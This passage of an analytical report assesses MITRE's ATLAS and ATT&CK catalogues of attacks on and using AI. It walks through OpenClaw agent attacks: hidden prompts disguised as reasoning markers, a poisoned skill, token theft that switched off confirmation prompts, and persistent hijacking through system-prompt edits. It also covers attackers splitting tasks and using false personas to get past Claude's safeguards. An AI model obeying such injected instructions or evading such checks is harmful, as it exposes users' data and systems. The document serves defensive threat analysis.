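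MITRE lists the OpenAI service as the target, but the attackers didn't trick OpenAI's model or break into OpenAI. The victim was the organisation they were spying on. The ATLAS summary mentions that the intruders also used web shells (hidden programs that let an attacker control a server) and tampered with Microsoft's Visual Studio programming tools, but MITRE didn't map either to a technique. PromptRiskDB's *SesameOp*, an unofficial copy of the entry, lists only one step, with one technique, under Command and Control. SesameOp is strong evidence that spies use AI services, but it doesn't show that they attack AI systems.

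### What the maturity labels add

The maturity labels cover the whole catalogue, including techniques that no case study in the first 45 uses. A hand count of the labels in the July file gives these totals:

| Maturity | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realized (a real attacker has used it) | 45 | 23 | 68 (38%) |
| Demonstrated (a red team or similar has made it work on a realistic system) | 51 | 41 | 92 (52%) |
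| Feasible (it has worked in research) | 5 | 13 | 18 (10%) |
| All | 101 | 77 | 178 |

Some of these techniques are ordinary intrusion methods borrowed from ATT&CK, which could make the overall share higher than the share for attacks specific to AI. MITRE marks 49 of the 178 techniques as applying only to "Enterprise" systems, and most of these are steps such as phishing or renting servers. Real attackers have used 46 of the other 129, or 36%, so the borrowed techniques raise the overall figure only slightly.

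A technique can count as realized because of only one of its variants. LLM Prompt Injection and its direct form are realized, but indirect injection, the kind hidden in the sales brochure, is still only demonstrated. A company that looked only at the parent technique might think criminals were already using prompts hidden in documents to control office assistants. Two of the five techniques in the brochure attack are realized, writing the prompt and sending data out through an agent's tools.

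The techniques MITRE developed with Zenity also have little incident evidence. MITRE added 15 entries in September 2025, almost all from that work, and ten months later only one, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, was labeled "realized". The label may be based on a case MITRE cites, in which attackers published a poisoned tool that stole users' private data.

The labels can also understate the evidence. MITRE rates Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as feasible, yet the same entry cites several reported frauds, including one that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE defines "realized" in terms of attacks on AI-enabled systems, which might exclude these frauds because the victims were people. But it labels Generate Malicious Commands as realized and cites LAMEHUG, malware that used a language model to attack Ukrainian organisations. That attack didn't target an AI system either.

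Command and Scripting Interpreter, the parent technique of PowerShell in ATT&CK, is a more extreme example. It is among the most common things intruders do, but ATLAS labels it only "demonstrated". OS Credential Dumping, or stealing passwords from a computer's memory, has the same label. Attackers have been doing both for years, so the label means only that MITRE has no recorded incident of either one involving AI.

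These details matter more now that MITRE (2026) has added a maturity filter to the ATLAS website to help users prioritise emerging and mature threats. Filtering for realized techniques removes deepfake phishing, credential dumping and the command interpreter from the list. The filter helps users find techniques with incident evidence, but a technique's absence from the filtered list is weak evidence that it is safe to ignore.

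### The same tests applied to ATT&CK

ATT&CK also has gaps. In version 15.1, 388 of its 839 techniques (46%) had no link to a named group. In ATLAS, 110 of 178 techniques (62%) have no recorded use by a real attacker. The difference is larger than these percentages suggest, because ATLAS uses a looser standard. An ATLAS technique counts as used after one incident, even if nobody knows who was behind it, whereas an ATT&CK technique counts only if somebody has attributed its use to a named group.

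ATLAS would do very badly by that standard. The attacker is unknown in eight of the first 14 incidents. The LAMEHUG case study is the only one that names a group ATT&CK tracks, APT28, which was also behind the Wi-Fi intrusion. ATT&CK v15.1, by comparison, tracked 152 groups. Besides attribution, named groups let a defender check whether an attacker has repeated an action, and let a red team copy an opponent with a known history.

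Repeated sightings are also rare in ATLAS. ATT&CK v15.1 lists 79 groups that got victims to open a malicious file, so a defender could expect to see this technique again. The clearest repeated target among the 14 ATLAS incidents is the online identity check, which appears in the tax fraud, the ID.me case and ProKYC, but the methods differ, from a hijacked camera to a wig. Criminals clearly want to pass identity checks, but three cases are too few to show which method a bank should expect next.

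Most of the incidents also rest on a single original investigation each. For SesameOp, MITRE cites only Microsoft, and for the malicious models on Hugging Face it cites only the security company ReversingLabs. The VirusTotal entry lists McAfee as the reporter but has no references. The ID.me case has some of the best evidence, because MITRE can cite the US Justice Department's announcements of the defendant's indictment and his sentence of six years and nine months.

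A single source isn't unusual in ATT&CK, where the entry on the Wi-Fi intrusion also relies on one report. The catalogues differ more in what MITRE does with the source. Curators took 18 techniques from the Wi-Fi report and added them to APT28's existing profile, whereas the SesameOp case study has one technique and an unknown attacker. Some of this difference may come from how MITRE divides the work between its catalogues, since it left the ordinary part of the SesameOp intrusion unmapped in ATLAS.

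Most ATLAS techniques have not turned up in two or more reports by different people. Users can fairly ask for that kind of repetition, though it would be unfair to expect ATLAS to match ATT&CK's totals, because ATT&CK started several years earlier and had many more attacks to study.

### Why there are so few incidents

There are at least four possible explanations for the low number of published incidents. Attackers may seldom attack AI systems, victims may not notice the attacks, victims may not disclose them, or attackers may have easier ways to get what they want. A count of published incidents can't show which of these apply.

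Suppose attackers fool the AI systems of 100 companies in a year. If 20 of those companies keep useful logs, half of the 20 notice the attack, and one in five of those publishes an account, ATLAS will get two new incidents:

100 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 2

ATLAS would also get two case studies if attackers fooled only four companies and half of them published what happened. The first situation calls for much better monitoring, but this one may not.

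The first explanation, that attacks are rare, is plausible because an attacker has little to gain from fooling most models. Fooling a face check that protects a tax account is worth the trouble, unlike manipulating a shop's product recommendations. If this explanation is right, incidents should increase as companies let AI agents handle money and confidential files, even if the companies' logs don't improve. Of the 27 entries that MITRE applies only to agents, real attackers have already used eight, including Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) also describes incidents involving one such agent, OpenClaw.

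Researchers could use decoys to test directly how often attackers use prompt injection, much as MITRE used honeypots in ATT&CK's early days. They could connect an AI assistant to a public mailbox, give it fake contracts and record every attempt to steal them. If thousands of ordinary phishing emails arrived but no prompt injections, attackers probably weren't using prompt injection much. Researchers would learn less from a decoy about attackers who pick a particular company and study it first.

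Some evidence also suggests that attacks go unseen. Norton could find the altered logos only because the phishing detector kept logs. Other attacks leave even less for a company to notice, because the attacker may test on a private copy of the model or ask questions like any other customer. MITRE recommends that companies log a model's inputs and outputs and, for agents, the steps they take and the tools they use. If poor logging is the main reason for the low count, companies that follow this advice should find many more attacks than similar companies that don't. Another test would be to search old logs for newly discovered attack methods.

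The third explanation is that many organisations don't disclose attacks on their systems. In at least three of the 14 cases, Tay, PyTorch and ID.me, the organisation responsible for the attacked system reported the attack. Security companies reported most of the others, often without naming a victim. If this were the main explanation, confidential reports to a regulator, an insurer or an industry group would contain many attacks that never become public.

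The incidents fit the fourth explanation best. The attackers in ShadowRay used an interface that had no password. Other criminals stole cloud logins to use expensive language models for free, and the security company Sysdig estimated that this could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. Neither group would have gained much by studying how the models worked.

The techniques for crafting misleading inputs show the same preference. In ATLAS, the three that use an algorithm to find the right change to an input are only demonstrated, while Manual Modification, in which the attacker changes the input by hand, is realized. MITRE's source for the phishing logos is a paper whose title begins "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". A gradient measures how each small change to the input would affect the model's answer.

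Microsoft's red team did more work in an exercise against one of its own Azure cloud services. It first found a valid account and took data out, much as an ordinary intruder would. According to PromptRiskDB, it then used the target's own model and data to design misleading inputs offline, tested them on the live service and used them in the real attack. The exercise shows that this longer attack is possible, but most criminals wouldn't bother with it because the account and the data would often be enough for them.

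However, investigators are experienced at finding stolen logins and malware, so they are most likely to report those attacks. Researchers could separate this bias from a real preference among attackers by studying companies with few ordinary weaknesses and good records of what their models do. If attackers target the models at those companies, they were taking easier routes elsewhere. If the companies still see no attacks on their models, such attacks are probably rare.

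### Sharing incidents privately

Some victims would never publish an account of an incident, and MITRE has tried to address this through the reporting route that its Secure AI project presented in 2024. These victims might still tell MITRE, especially if the people who saw the report couldn't identify the company.

The catalogue shows little sign of the results so far. MITRE added eight of the 14 incidents between March and December 2025, and it cites public reports for all eight. One of them, the altered-logos case, appears to have come from a user, because MITRE announced only one new case study in the month it was added and described it as a user submission. But it reached ATLAS 33 months after the attack, and researchers had already written about it.

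The private reports may be more useful than this suggests, because organisations could be exchanging warnings that never become case studies. But companies that don't receive those warnings can't use them, and outsiders can't judge whether the scheme is finding hidden attacks. MITRE could help them judge without exposing any victim by publishing how many reports it receives each year, how many involve real attackers and how many were already public. If most were not already public, that would be strong evidence that organisations' silence was keeping the number of case studies down.

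### Cataloguing attacks before criminals use them

A defender of ATLAS can argue that it shouldn't wait for incidents. If researchers have shown that a stranger can take files from an AI assistant by sending it an email, a company has good reason to fix the assistant before a criminal tries the same attack. ATT&CK also accepts some techniques from red teams.

Two exercises from 2023 support this argument. In May, a researcher who publishes as Embrace the Red showed that a hidden prompt on a website could make ChatGPT leak a user's conversation. The prompt told ChatGPT to include an image in its answer and to put the conversation into the image's web address. When the user's browser fetched the image, it sent the conversation to the attacker. By November the researcher had done almost the same thing to Google's chatbot, Bard, with a prompt in a shared document, and Google fixed the problem.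 A weakness that appears in two companies' products within months is worth describing in general terms, so that other companies can check for it.

The benefit came more from the research than from ATLAS, though. The researcher's work let Google fix Bard, and MITRE added the case more than a year later, in April 2025. The timing was similar for malicious model files. In August 2023 a researcher showed how to hide malware in an AI model and use it to get into a company's network. In early 2025 ReversingLabs found real malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The 2023 demonstration was a good warning of what criminals would do, but MITRE didn't add it to ATLAS until April 2025, on the same day as the ReversingLabs case.

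Exercises are a worse guide to priorities. At least ten of the 31 involve prompt injection, compared with one of the 14 incidents, Skynet, where the injection failed. A security team that ranked threats by the number of ATLAS case studies would put prompt injection near the top, but the incidents point to exposed servers, stolen logins and untrusted downloads. Researchers have good reasons to study prompt injection, since it is new and affects many products, but those reasons have little to do with how often criminals use it.

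Companies also disagree about how serious some demonstrations are. Researchers at Lumia Security extracted login tokens from the memory of desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, then used them to read and alter a victim's chats. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as "informational", and Microsoft replied that the attack didn't cross a security boundary. The attacker must already have access to the victim's computer, and could use that access to do plenty of other damage. MITRE includes the companies' replies in the case study, which helps readers decide how much weight to give the case, since an attack that needs only an email could carry the same "demonstrated" label.

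A company should want more evidence for a defence that takes more time or money. MITRE recommends restricting an agent's use of tools once it has read untrusted text, for example by asking the user to confirm each action. In the brochure attack, the employee would have seen a request to email contract prices to a stranger. An exercise is enough reason to add that step where an agent can send confidential data, because confirming takes a few seconds and the possible loss is large. Paying a team to watch around the clock for algorithmically designed inputs needs stronger evidence, and most companies would do better to secure their logins and servers first.

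## The OpenClaw investigation: describing a new AI agent quickly

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can clear an inbox, send emails, manage a calendar and check in for flights, according to MITRE's *Protecting the Systems Behind Our Everyday* (2026). To do this, it needs access to the user's accounts. It can also run commands on the computer. Users extend it with "skills", folders of instructions and files that anyone can publish on a marketplace called ClawHub.

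In late January 2026, more than 20,000 people starred OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub within 24 hours, according to Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*. The project was then called Clawdbot. It became Moltbot after Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, and OpenClaw a few days later. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* reports that by 31 January the internet-scanning company Censys had found over 21,000 copies exposed to the public internet.

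OpenClaw was a hard test for ATLAS because most of the ATLAS techniques for AI agents were only a few months old, and MITRE had written them before OpenClaw became popular. On 9 February MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw, which Cunningham and Dotter describe as the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report. MITRE's staff mapped published accounts of the attacks to ATLAS and combined the results in a single graph. The investigation describes attacks that other people carried out and reports no tests by MITRE, although MITRE's newsletter presents the work as "rigorous testing".

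### Four attacks in ten days

MITRE dates the first case to 25 January. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for the title of Clawdbot's control page and found hundreds of these pages. Some had no login, and O'Reilly showed that a badly configured proxy could let an attacker past the login. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* divides the attack into ten steps. The agent's configuration file contained keys for Anthropic, Telegram, Slack and Signal in plain text. O'Reilly could also send the agent prompts, which revealed its system prompt and gave O'Reilly full control inside the isolated container where it ran. O'Reilly could have carried out the last two steps, stealing chat histories and impersonating the user, but didn't.

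The second case, dated 26 January, was a poisoned skill called "What Would Elon Do?". PromptRiskDB's *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill* gives eleven steps, and these are the main ones:

| What happened | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher wrote a prompt that would make an agent contact the researcher's server | LLM Prompt Crafting | Resource Development |
| Users downloaded the skill, whose page didn't show all its files | AI Agent Tool (a form of supply chain compromise) | Initial Access |
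| A user asked "what would Elon do?", which started the skill | Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Execution |
| The agent read the hidden prompt | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | Execution |
| The agent asked for permission, and the server's name looked enough like the marketplace's for the user to agree | Masquerading | Defense Evasion |
| The agent ran the command | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Privilege Escalation |

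The command only contacted the server, and the researcher then warned the user about running skills without reading them. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the researcher had used a script to inflate the count, so it is a poor measure of how many people installed the skill. The agent in this case was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, rather than OpenClaw. Several agents use the same format for skills, according to the security company Snyk, so a poisoned skill can work in more than one product.

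In the third case, dated 1 February, a victim only had to click a link. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution* credits the attack to DepthFirst. A script on the linked page opened the victim's OpenClaw control page in the background and directed it to connect to the researchers' server. The control page connected without checking the address and sent its access token. The script used the token to log in to OpenClaw on the victim's computer, turned off user confirmation for dangerous commands, and made the agent run commands directly on the computer instead of in the container. The attack took milliseconds and didn't require fooling the language model. The flaw has a CVE number, like other software flaws.

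Researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer carried out the fourth attack, dated 3 February. It has the longest path, with 18 steps and 17 techniques in PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*. OpenClaw uses special markers to separate parts of the model's text, such as its reasoning and its final answer. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* explains that an attacker can imitate these markers to pass off a hidden prompt as the model's reasoning. The researchers' web page made the agent run a script without telling the user. The script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, and from then on the agent took commands from the researchers' server.

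### What real attackers were doing

Researchers carried out all four attacks. PromptRiskDB labels the first, third and fourth as exercises and describes the second as a harmless proof of concept. The first is the least clear example of an exercise, because O'Reilly found credentials on strangers' computers rather than a test machine. That attack resembles the Clearview AI case, which MITRE labels an incident.

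Criminals were attacking OpenClaw users in the same weeks. Snyk dates one campaign of malicious skills to 27–29 January, starting the day after MITRE dates the harmless one. Some of the skills targeted the files where OpenClaw keeps its personality and memory, which could have changed the agent's behaviour permanently. SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills* reports that attackers put 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub in a campaign called ClawHavoc, probably the same one or a continuation of it. MITRE's investigation includes neither report among its cases, although Snyk dates the campaign to well before 9 February.

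Each of MITRE's case summaries mentions researchers, so a careful reader can tell that they did the work. But MITRE introduces the cases as "critical incidents", and Sundar's announcement refers to techniques that "adversaries rely on". The maturity labels in MITRE's table don't make this clear either, because they describe a technique's record across all AI systems. For example, MITRE rates exfiltration through an agent's tools as realized, but that doesn't mean anyone had done it to OpenClaw.

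The distinction soon got lost. *OpenClaw attacks* (2026), by the security vendor Adversa AI, said MITRE had documented "four confirmed attack cases" and used the phrase "real scenarios" in its headline. The attacks did work, so "confirmed" is defensible, but a customer would probably assume there were victims.

### How MITRE chose the likeliest techniques

MITRE judged likelihood mainly by looking for techniques that recurred across the attack paths, and it also used maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". The recurring techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, making the agent use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. Sundar calls such techniques "chokepoints" because blocking one should stop several attacks.

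Four cases are a very small sample. A technique that appears in two of them has a share of 50%, and a fifth case without it would cut that to 40%. The cases also came only from researchers.

A common technique isn't necessarily a chokepoint, either. Prompt injection appears in three of the four cases, but a perfect defence against it would not have protected the victim of the one-click attack. Limiting what the agent can run is a better candidate, because all four attackers got or could have got the agent to run commands. Even that might not have stopped ClawHavoc, which relied partly on "ClickFix" tricks, where a person follows fake instructions and runs the malicious command themselves. MITRE's ranking is a reasonable summary of what researchers had shown by early February, but weak evidence of what criminals were likely to do.

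### Seven new techniques

MITRE reported discovering "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw" but did not mark which seven. Most of the techniques in its table are older. For example, AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation both date from November 2025, and Zenity lists the second among its own contributions.

The July data file from MITRE contains four likely candidates, all created on 30 January 2026:

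| Technique | Identifier | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Escape to Host | AML.T0105 | Breaks out of a container onto the computer that runs it |
| Exploitation for Credential Access | AML.T0106 | Uses a software flaw to steal credentials |
| Exploitation for Defense Evasion | AML.T0107 | Uses a software flaw to get around a security feature |
| AI Agent | AML.T0108 | Controls a victim's system through an agent already on it |

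A fifth was probably Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, which Vectra AI lists as part of the February release. The other two may be sub-techniques, numbered under older parent techniques.

The first three entries in the table come from ATT&CK and apply to all sorts of software, not just OpenClaw. Only AI Agent describes something that requires an agent. This is still a good result for ATLAS, because MITRE could describe most of what researchers did to an unfamiliar product with entries it already had, and the main gaps were ordinary intrusion methods that it could borrow from ATT&CK.

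These techniques have a creation date of 30 January, which is odd because their best examples come from the third and fourth cases, which are dated later. MITRE may have seen the research early, or it may have started the entries for another reason and rewritten them later.

### Days instead of months

ATT&CK's next release after these attacks was version 19, on 28 April. If the cases had waited for a release on that schedule, they would have reached users about three months after they happened:

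| Case | MITRE's date | Days until MITRE's report | Days until the next ATT&CK release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control pages | 25 January | 15 | 93 |
| Poisoned skill | 26 January | 14 | 92 |
| One-click attack | 1 February | 8 | 86 |
| Control through a web page | 3 February | 6 | 84 |

Those are the shortest possible waits for ATT&CK, since they assume that curators finish every entry in time. The gap between versions 19 and 20 was 168 days, so the wait for an attack published just after the April release would have been almost twice as long. But the OpenClaw cases are also unusual for ATLAS, because most of the case studies it added in July described attacks at least ten months old.

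The report still came 11 days after the end of the campaign that Snyk describes. OpenClaw's users needed a fix or a warning within hours, and a catalogue is a poor way to deliver either. The better reason for MITRE to publish quickly is that security companies start writing about a new product at once. Without common terms, each company makes up its own, and MITRE then has to persuade them to change.

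### What the speed cost

The report was least complete on defences. For three techniques, MITRE wrote "Still Under Investigation" instead of listing any. Two of the three, Escape to Host and Modify AI Agent Configuration, caused most of the damage in the one-click attack.

Some categories also overlapped. MITRE's February table gives the same explanation, word for word, for Drive-by Compromise and "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application", so an analyst couldn't have used it to choose between them. By the end of July MITRE had written a rule to separate them. If an agent reads a malicious prompt on the attacker's own website, as in HiddenLayer's attack, the technique may be Drive-by Compromise. If the attacker plants the prompt through the victim's public-facing application, it may be Prompt Smuggling, which the catalogue now calls Prompt Infiltration. The February table doesn't include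 identifiers, so a reader who has only the old name can't look the technique up by number.

The entries also show signs of haste. PromptRiskDB's copies label O'Reilly's typing into the agent's chat "Indirect" and the prompt hidden in a skill "Direct", which is backwards by ATLAS's definitions. That mistake could be PromptRiskDB's, but MITRE's own file contains another. It maps both AML.T0106 and AML.T0107 to the same ATT&CK technique, T1211, although ATT&CK has a separate technique, T1212, for stealing credentials through a software flaw.

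At least one of the new names seems to have lasted less than six months. The July file has no AML.T0104, which was probably the number for Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool. The same behaviour is now listed as AML.T0115.002, under a new parent that also covers poisoned models and datasets. This makes sense because an attacker can publish all three in much the same way, but anyone who labelled a rule or report with the old number has to change it. MITRE rates the new entry as realized and cites a report on malicious Clawdbot skills, which the investigation left out.

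MITRE avoided the worst risk of working from a single product, which is naming techniques after its features. None of the four techniques from 30 January mentions skills, gateways or OpenClaw, and they would still make sense if everyone stopped using OpenClaw. That was fortunate, since the product had three names within about a week. AML.CS0048 still has ClawdBot in its title, while MITRE's report calls the same case OpenClaw, and the case number connects them.

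MITRE could make later corrections less disruptive by marking quick entries as provisional for a few months, much as it let users try ATT&CK's sub-techniques before making them official. Vendors would then know which entry numbers might change before building them into products.

### Who used the new identifiers

OpenClaw's developers used ATLAS before MITRE published anything about the agent. Their documentation included a threat model (a structured list of what could go wrong) based on ATLAS and dated 4 February. The documentation also lists O'Reilly, the researcher from the first case, as a security contact.

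The current version, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, sorts threats by ATLAS tactic but maps them to only nine identifiers, none of which is from 2026 or specific to agents. One, "AML.T0009 Collection", looks like a typo for the tactic AML.TA0009. The developers have reorganised the document since February, so they have had a chance to add the newer techniques. They also don't accept vulnerability reports about public internet exposure, or about prompt injection that breaks no other security boundary. Under that policy, much of what MITRE described in the first case may not count as a flaw in OpenClaw.

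There is little other evidence of use. In April, Ivy Oeltjenbruns made a diagram of HiddenLayer's attack in *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* and cited the attack's ATLAS case number, AML.CS0051. This is real reuse, but by one person, and the diagram gives 3 February as the "incident date". The AI security company Gray Swan published a map of its products' coverage, *Atlas map* (2026), four days after MITRE's report. The map uses a version of ATLAS from October 2025, but four days was too soon to expect a newer one.

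Vendors such as Vectra AI and Adversa AI have written about the new techniques. There is no sign so far of a detection rule, test or outside incident report labelled with any number from AML.T0105 to AML.T0108. Companies may use them privately, and ten months is not long. ATT&CK also got little response in its first months, but it didn't have a product with tens of thousands of exposed users to draw attention to it. MITRE described the investigation as the first in a series, but Cunningham and Dotter mentioned no second report when they reviewed the project three months later.

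## Which vocabulary describes attacks that involve AI

OpenClaw fell under ATLAS because researchers were attacking an AI agent. Many other attacks use AI as a tool without targeting it. For example, malware may use a language model to write its commands, or a fraudster may use AI to fake a colleague's voice. ATT&CK and ATLAS now each include some techniques that use AI as a tool and some that target it. The ATT&CK numbers below match Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a copy of the v20 matrix made for people studying for security exams.

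| What the attacker does | Role of the AI | Closest entry in ATT&CK | Closest entry in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes a voice or video to deceive someone | Tool | Generate Content (T1683) | Deepfake-Assisted Phishing |
| Has a language model write commands for malware | Tool | Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) | Generate Malicious Commands |
| Types malicious instructions into a chatbot | Target | Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct |
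| Hides instructions in a document that an assistant reads | Target | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| Trains a copy of the target model to practise on | Target | Develop Capabilities (T1587), which is much broader | Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) |

Even where both catalogues have an entry, the labels give different information. ATT&CK's text on fake audio and video, as copied by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, also covers material made by hand with editing tools. A reader who sees only that label can't tell whether the attacker used AI. This suits ATT&CK's usual approach, since the victim of a fake video faces much the same problem however the attacker made it.

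### What ATT&CK v20 added

ATT&CK described attackers' use of AI before it described attacks on AI. By the April 2026 release, it had entries for generating content and for querying public AI services to research a target. The October release, v20, has nine more Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques than April's. At least three concern attacks on AI systems: the two kinds of prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents, which 三村 also lists among the additions.

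MITRE describes the new material as "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". It doesn't define the terms in its release notes, but presumably AI-focused techniques target AI and AI-enabled ones use it.

ATT&CK and ATLAS both put direct and indirect prompt injection under Execution, so they at least treat an awkward case consistently. But ATT&CK lists the two as separate techniques, whereas ATLAS has a parent technique with direct, indirect and triggered injection beneath it. If an incident report mentions "a prompt injection" without details, an analyst using ATLAS can choose the parent, but one using ATT&CK has to guess which kind it was or leave the step without a precise label.

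The new entry for indirect injection is also a little surprising. The July ATLAS file still rated the technique as only demonstrated, yet three months later it was in ATT&CK, which has a stricter standard of evidence. MITRE may have learned of an incident in between, or it may have relied on ATT&CK's exception for techniques that attackers are likely to adopt. ATT&CK has no maturity label that would show which explanation is right.

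v20 also adds a campaign entry for what MITRE calls an "AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure", in which the attackers used AI. Listing it as a campaign doesn't mean that AI made the breach possible, or that the intruders did anything a person couldn't have done.

ATT&CK already had one such campaign, the espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used agents built on Claude Code against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's copy of the campaign description, the attackers split the attacks into small tasks and adopted false personas to get past Claude's safeguards. The agents then carried out most of the operation.

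In this operation, the attackers had to manipulate Claude before it would help them break into their victims' systems. ATLAS calls that first step LLM Jailbreak, and ATT&CK has names for the intrusions that followed. An analyst who used only ATLAS would leave out most of what happened to the victims, while one who used only ATT&CK would have trouble describing how the attackers manipulated Claude.

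### A boundary without a clear rule

MITRE doesn't appear to have published a rule for choosing between ATT&CK and ATLAS. The ATT&CK v20 release notes announce techniques that ATLAS already had, but don't mention ATLAS. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense comes closest when it says its work on ATLAS is meant to prepare defenders for "adversary behavior targeting AI". But that phrase doesn't fit the LAMEHUG and SesameOp case studies, in which attackers used AI services against other targets.

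Organizations outside MITRE have had to decide for themselves how to use ATT&CK and ATLAS together. *LLM Threat Atlas* (July 2026), a threat report from the French security company Intrinsec, combines the two and reserves ATLAS for "AI-native techniques". This division is more useful than sorting attacks by whether AI is the tool or the target, because it applies to each step of an attack instead of the attack as a whole.

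An AI gateway such as LiteLLM passes a company's requests to several language models, so it may hold the keys to the company's accounts with the models' makers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, examines attacks in which intruders exploited these gateways, stole credentials, made sure they could return, and mined cryptocurrency. The target was AI infrastructure, but all of these actions are familiar from attacks on other systems. ATT&CK lists the break-in as Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) and the mining as Resource Hijacking (T1496).

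A workable rule would be to use ATLAS when a step depends on how a model learns or responds, and ATT&CK otherwise. Hiding instructions in a brochure works only if the model treats data as instructions, so it belongs in ATLAS. ATT&CK covers stealing a gateway's keys, because that step doesn't depend on the model. Some steps would still be hard to classify, such as when the assistant in the brochure attack emails out the contract prices. It uses an ordinary mail system, but it does so because of the hidden instructions. An analyst might reasonably give that step a label from each catalogue.

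The rule also has to cover attacks that mix the two. Intrinsec ranks supply-chain attacks and the abuse of agents and their tools as the most important current risks to companies' language-model systems, because it found the most public reports on them. Those reports include research as well as incidents, so they are weak evidence of what criminals prefer. They do show that a company would need both vocabularies, because tricking an agent into misusing a tool is specific to AI, while slipping malicious code into a software package is a much older technique.

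MITRE has some of the tools needed to link its catalogues. Its July data file for ATLAS includes a field for the equivalent ATT&CK entry, so a program can match Reconnaissance across the two. The file is older than ATT&CK v20 and can't link to ATT&CK's new prompt injection entries. MITRE also lists ATLAS techniques in D3FEND, its catalogue of defences, which connects attacks to the files, accounts and other objects they affect. But the *Indirect* page in D3FEND lists no such objects for indirect prompt injection, so defenders who look up the attack there won't find a defence until someone contributes them, as MITRE asks readers to do.

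### The labels in reports of real attacks

Investigators have used ATT&CK even in cases where AI was central. The largest example, Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarises what each account did and labels the behaviour with ATT&CK techniques.

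| Report | AI's part in the attacks | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | Attackers used Claude | ATT&CK |
| CERT Polska, on the December 2025 attacks | A language model may have written one of the wipers | ATT&CK |
| Intrinsec, July 2026 | Mostly the target, in incidents and research | Both |

Three reports are too few to show how common each choice is. But the first two fit the rule above, because in both, someone used AI to help carry out a conventional intrusion.

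Anthropic's study is also the best available test of whether ATT&CK can describe such intrusions. Guru and colleagues found an ATT&CK category for each of the 13,873 observations they recorded. The most common technique was Develop Capabilities, which 574 of the accounts (69%) used, nearly all to write malware. The next most common were disguising files, collecting data from a computer, and interfering with security software.

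That perfect fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic chose these 832 accounts from a larger number for having enough detail to map to ATT&CK. It then extracted techniques from written summaries, so it could easily have missed behaviour that has no technique number. The numbers are also becoming outdated. Anthropic used version 18 of ATT&CK, although version 19 was five weeks old when the study came out. Going by Rees's copy, neither of the columns that replaced Defense Evasion includes the fourth most common technique, Impair Defenses (T1562).

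### The missing number for autonomy

Guru and colleagues themselves argue that ATT&CK has an important gap, because it has no technique number for an AI agent that plans an intrusion, decides what to do next and carries it out without a person. The operation disclosed in November 2025 received Anthropic's maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which was more than the median account's 16 techniques but fewer than several low-risk accounts used.

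Across all the accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the risk score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that the technique counts account for:

0.27² ≈ 0.07, or 7%

So a long list of techniques is a poor sign of a dangerous attacker, at least by Anthropic's measure. This result depends on how Anthropic designed its score, which adds points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. An account can score highly for developing working malware even if nobody has used it.

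The kind of technique an account used was more informative than the number of techniques. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between computers inside a network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. ATT&CK labels could therefore help identify higher-risk accounts, even though they couldn't explain what made the November operation unusual.

Suppose an intruder steals a password, logs in to a second computer and copies its files over a day, while an AI agent does the same in two minutes. Both attacks map to the same three ATT&CK techniques, and the same detection rules should catch them. But the defender has a day to respond to the intruder and almost no time to respond to the agent, and Anthropic is right that this difference matters.

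It is less obvious that the difference needs a technique number. A technique is a way of reaching a goal, whereas autonomy describes who carries out the techniques and how fast. MITRE could record autonomy in the campaign entry, for example by stating how much of the work people did. The best argument for a separate technique is that an agent may leave distinctive traces, such as hundreds of varied commands in a few minutes. If defenders can detect those traces, autonomy would pass one of ATT&CK's tests for a new entry.

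ATLAS doesn't solve the problem, because it covers attacks on AI, not an AI agent's attack on an ordinary network. Neither catalogue therefore covers the behaviour that worries Anthropic most. In June the company was discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover it. Four months later v20 added the prompt injection techniques, but Rees's copy of the Execution column contains nothing for autonomous operation.

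### Other people's classifications

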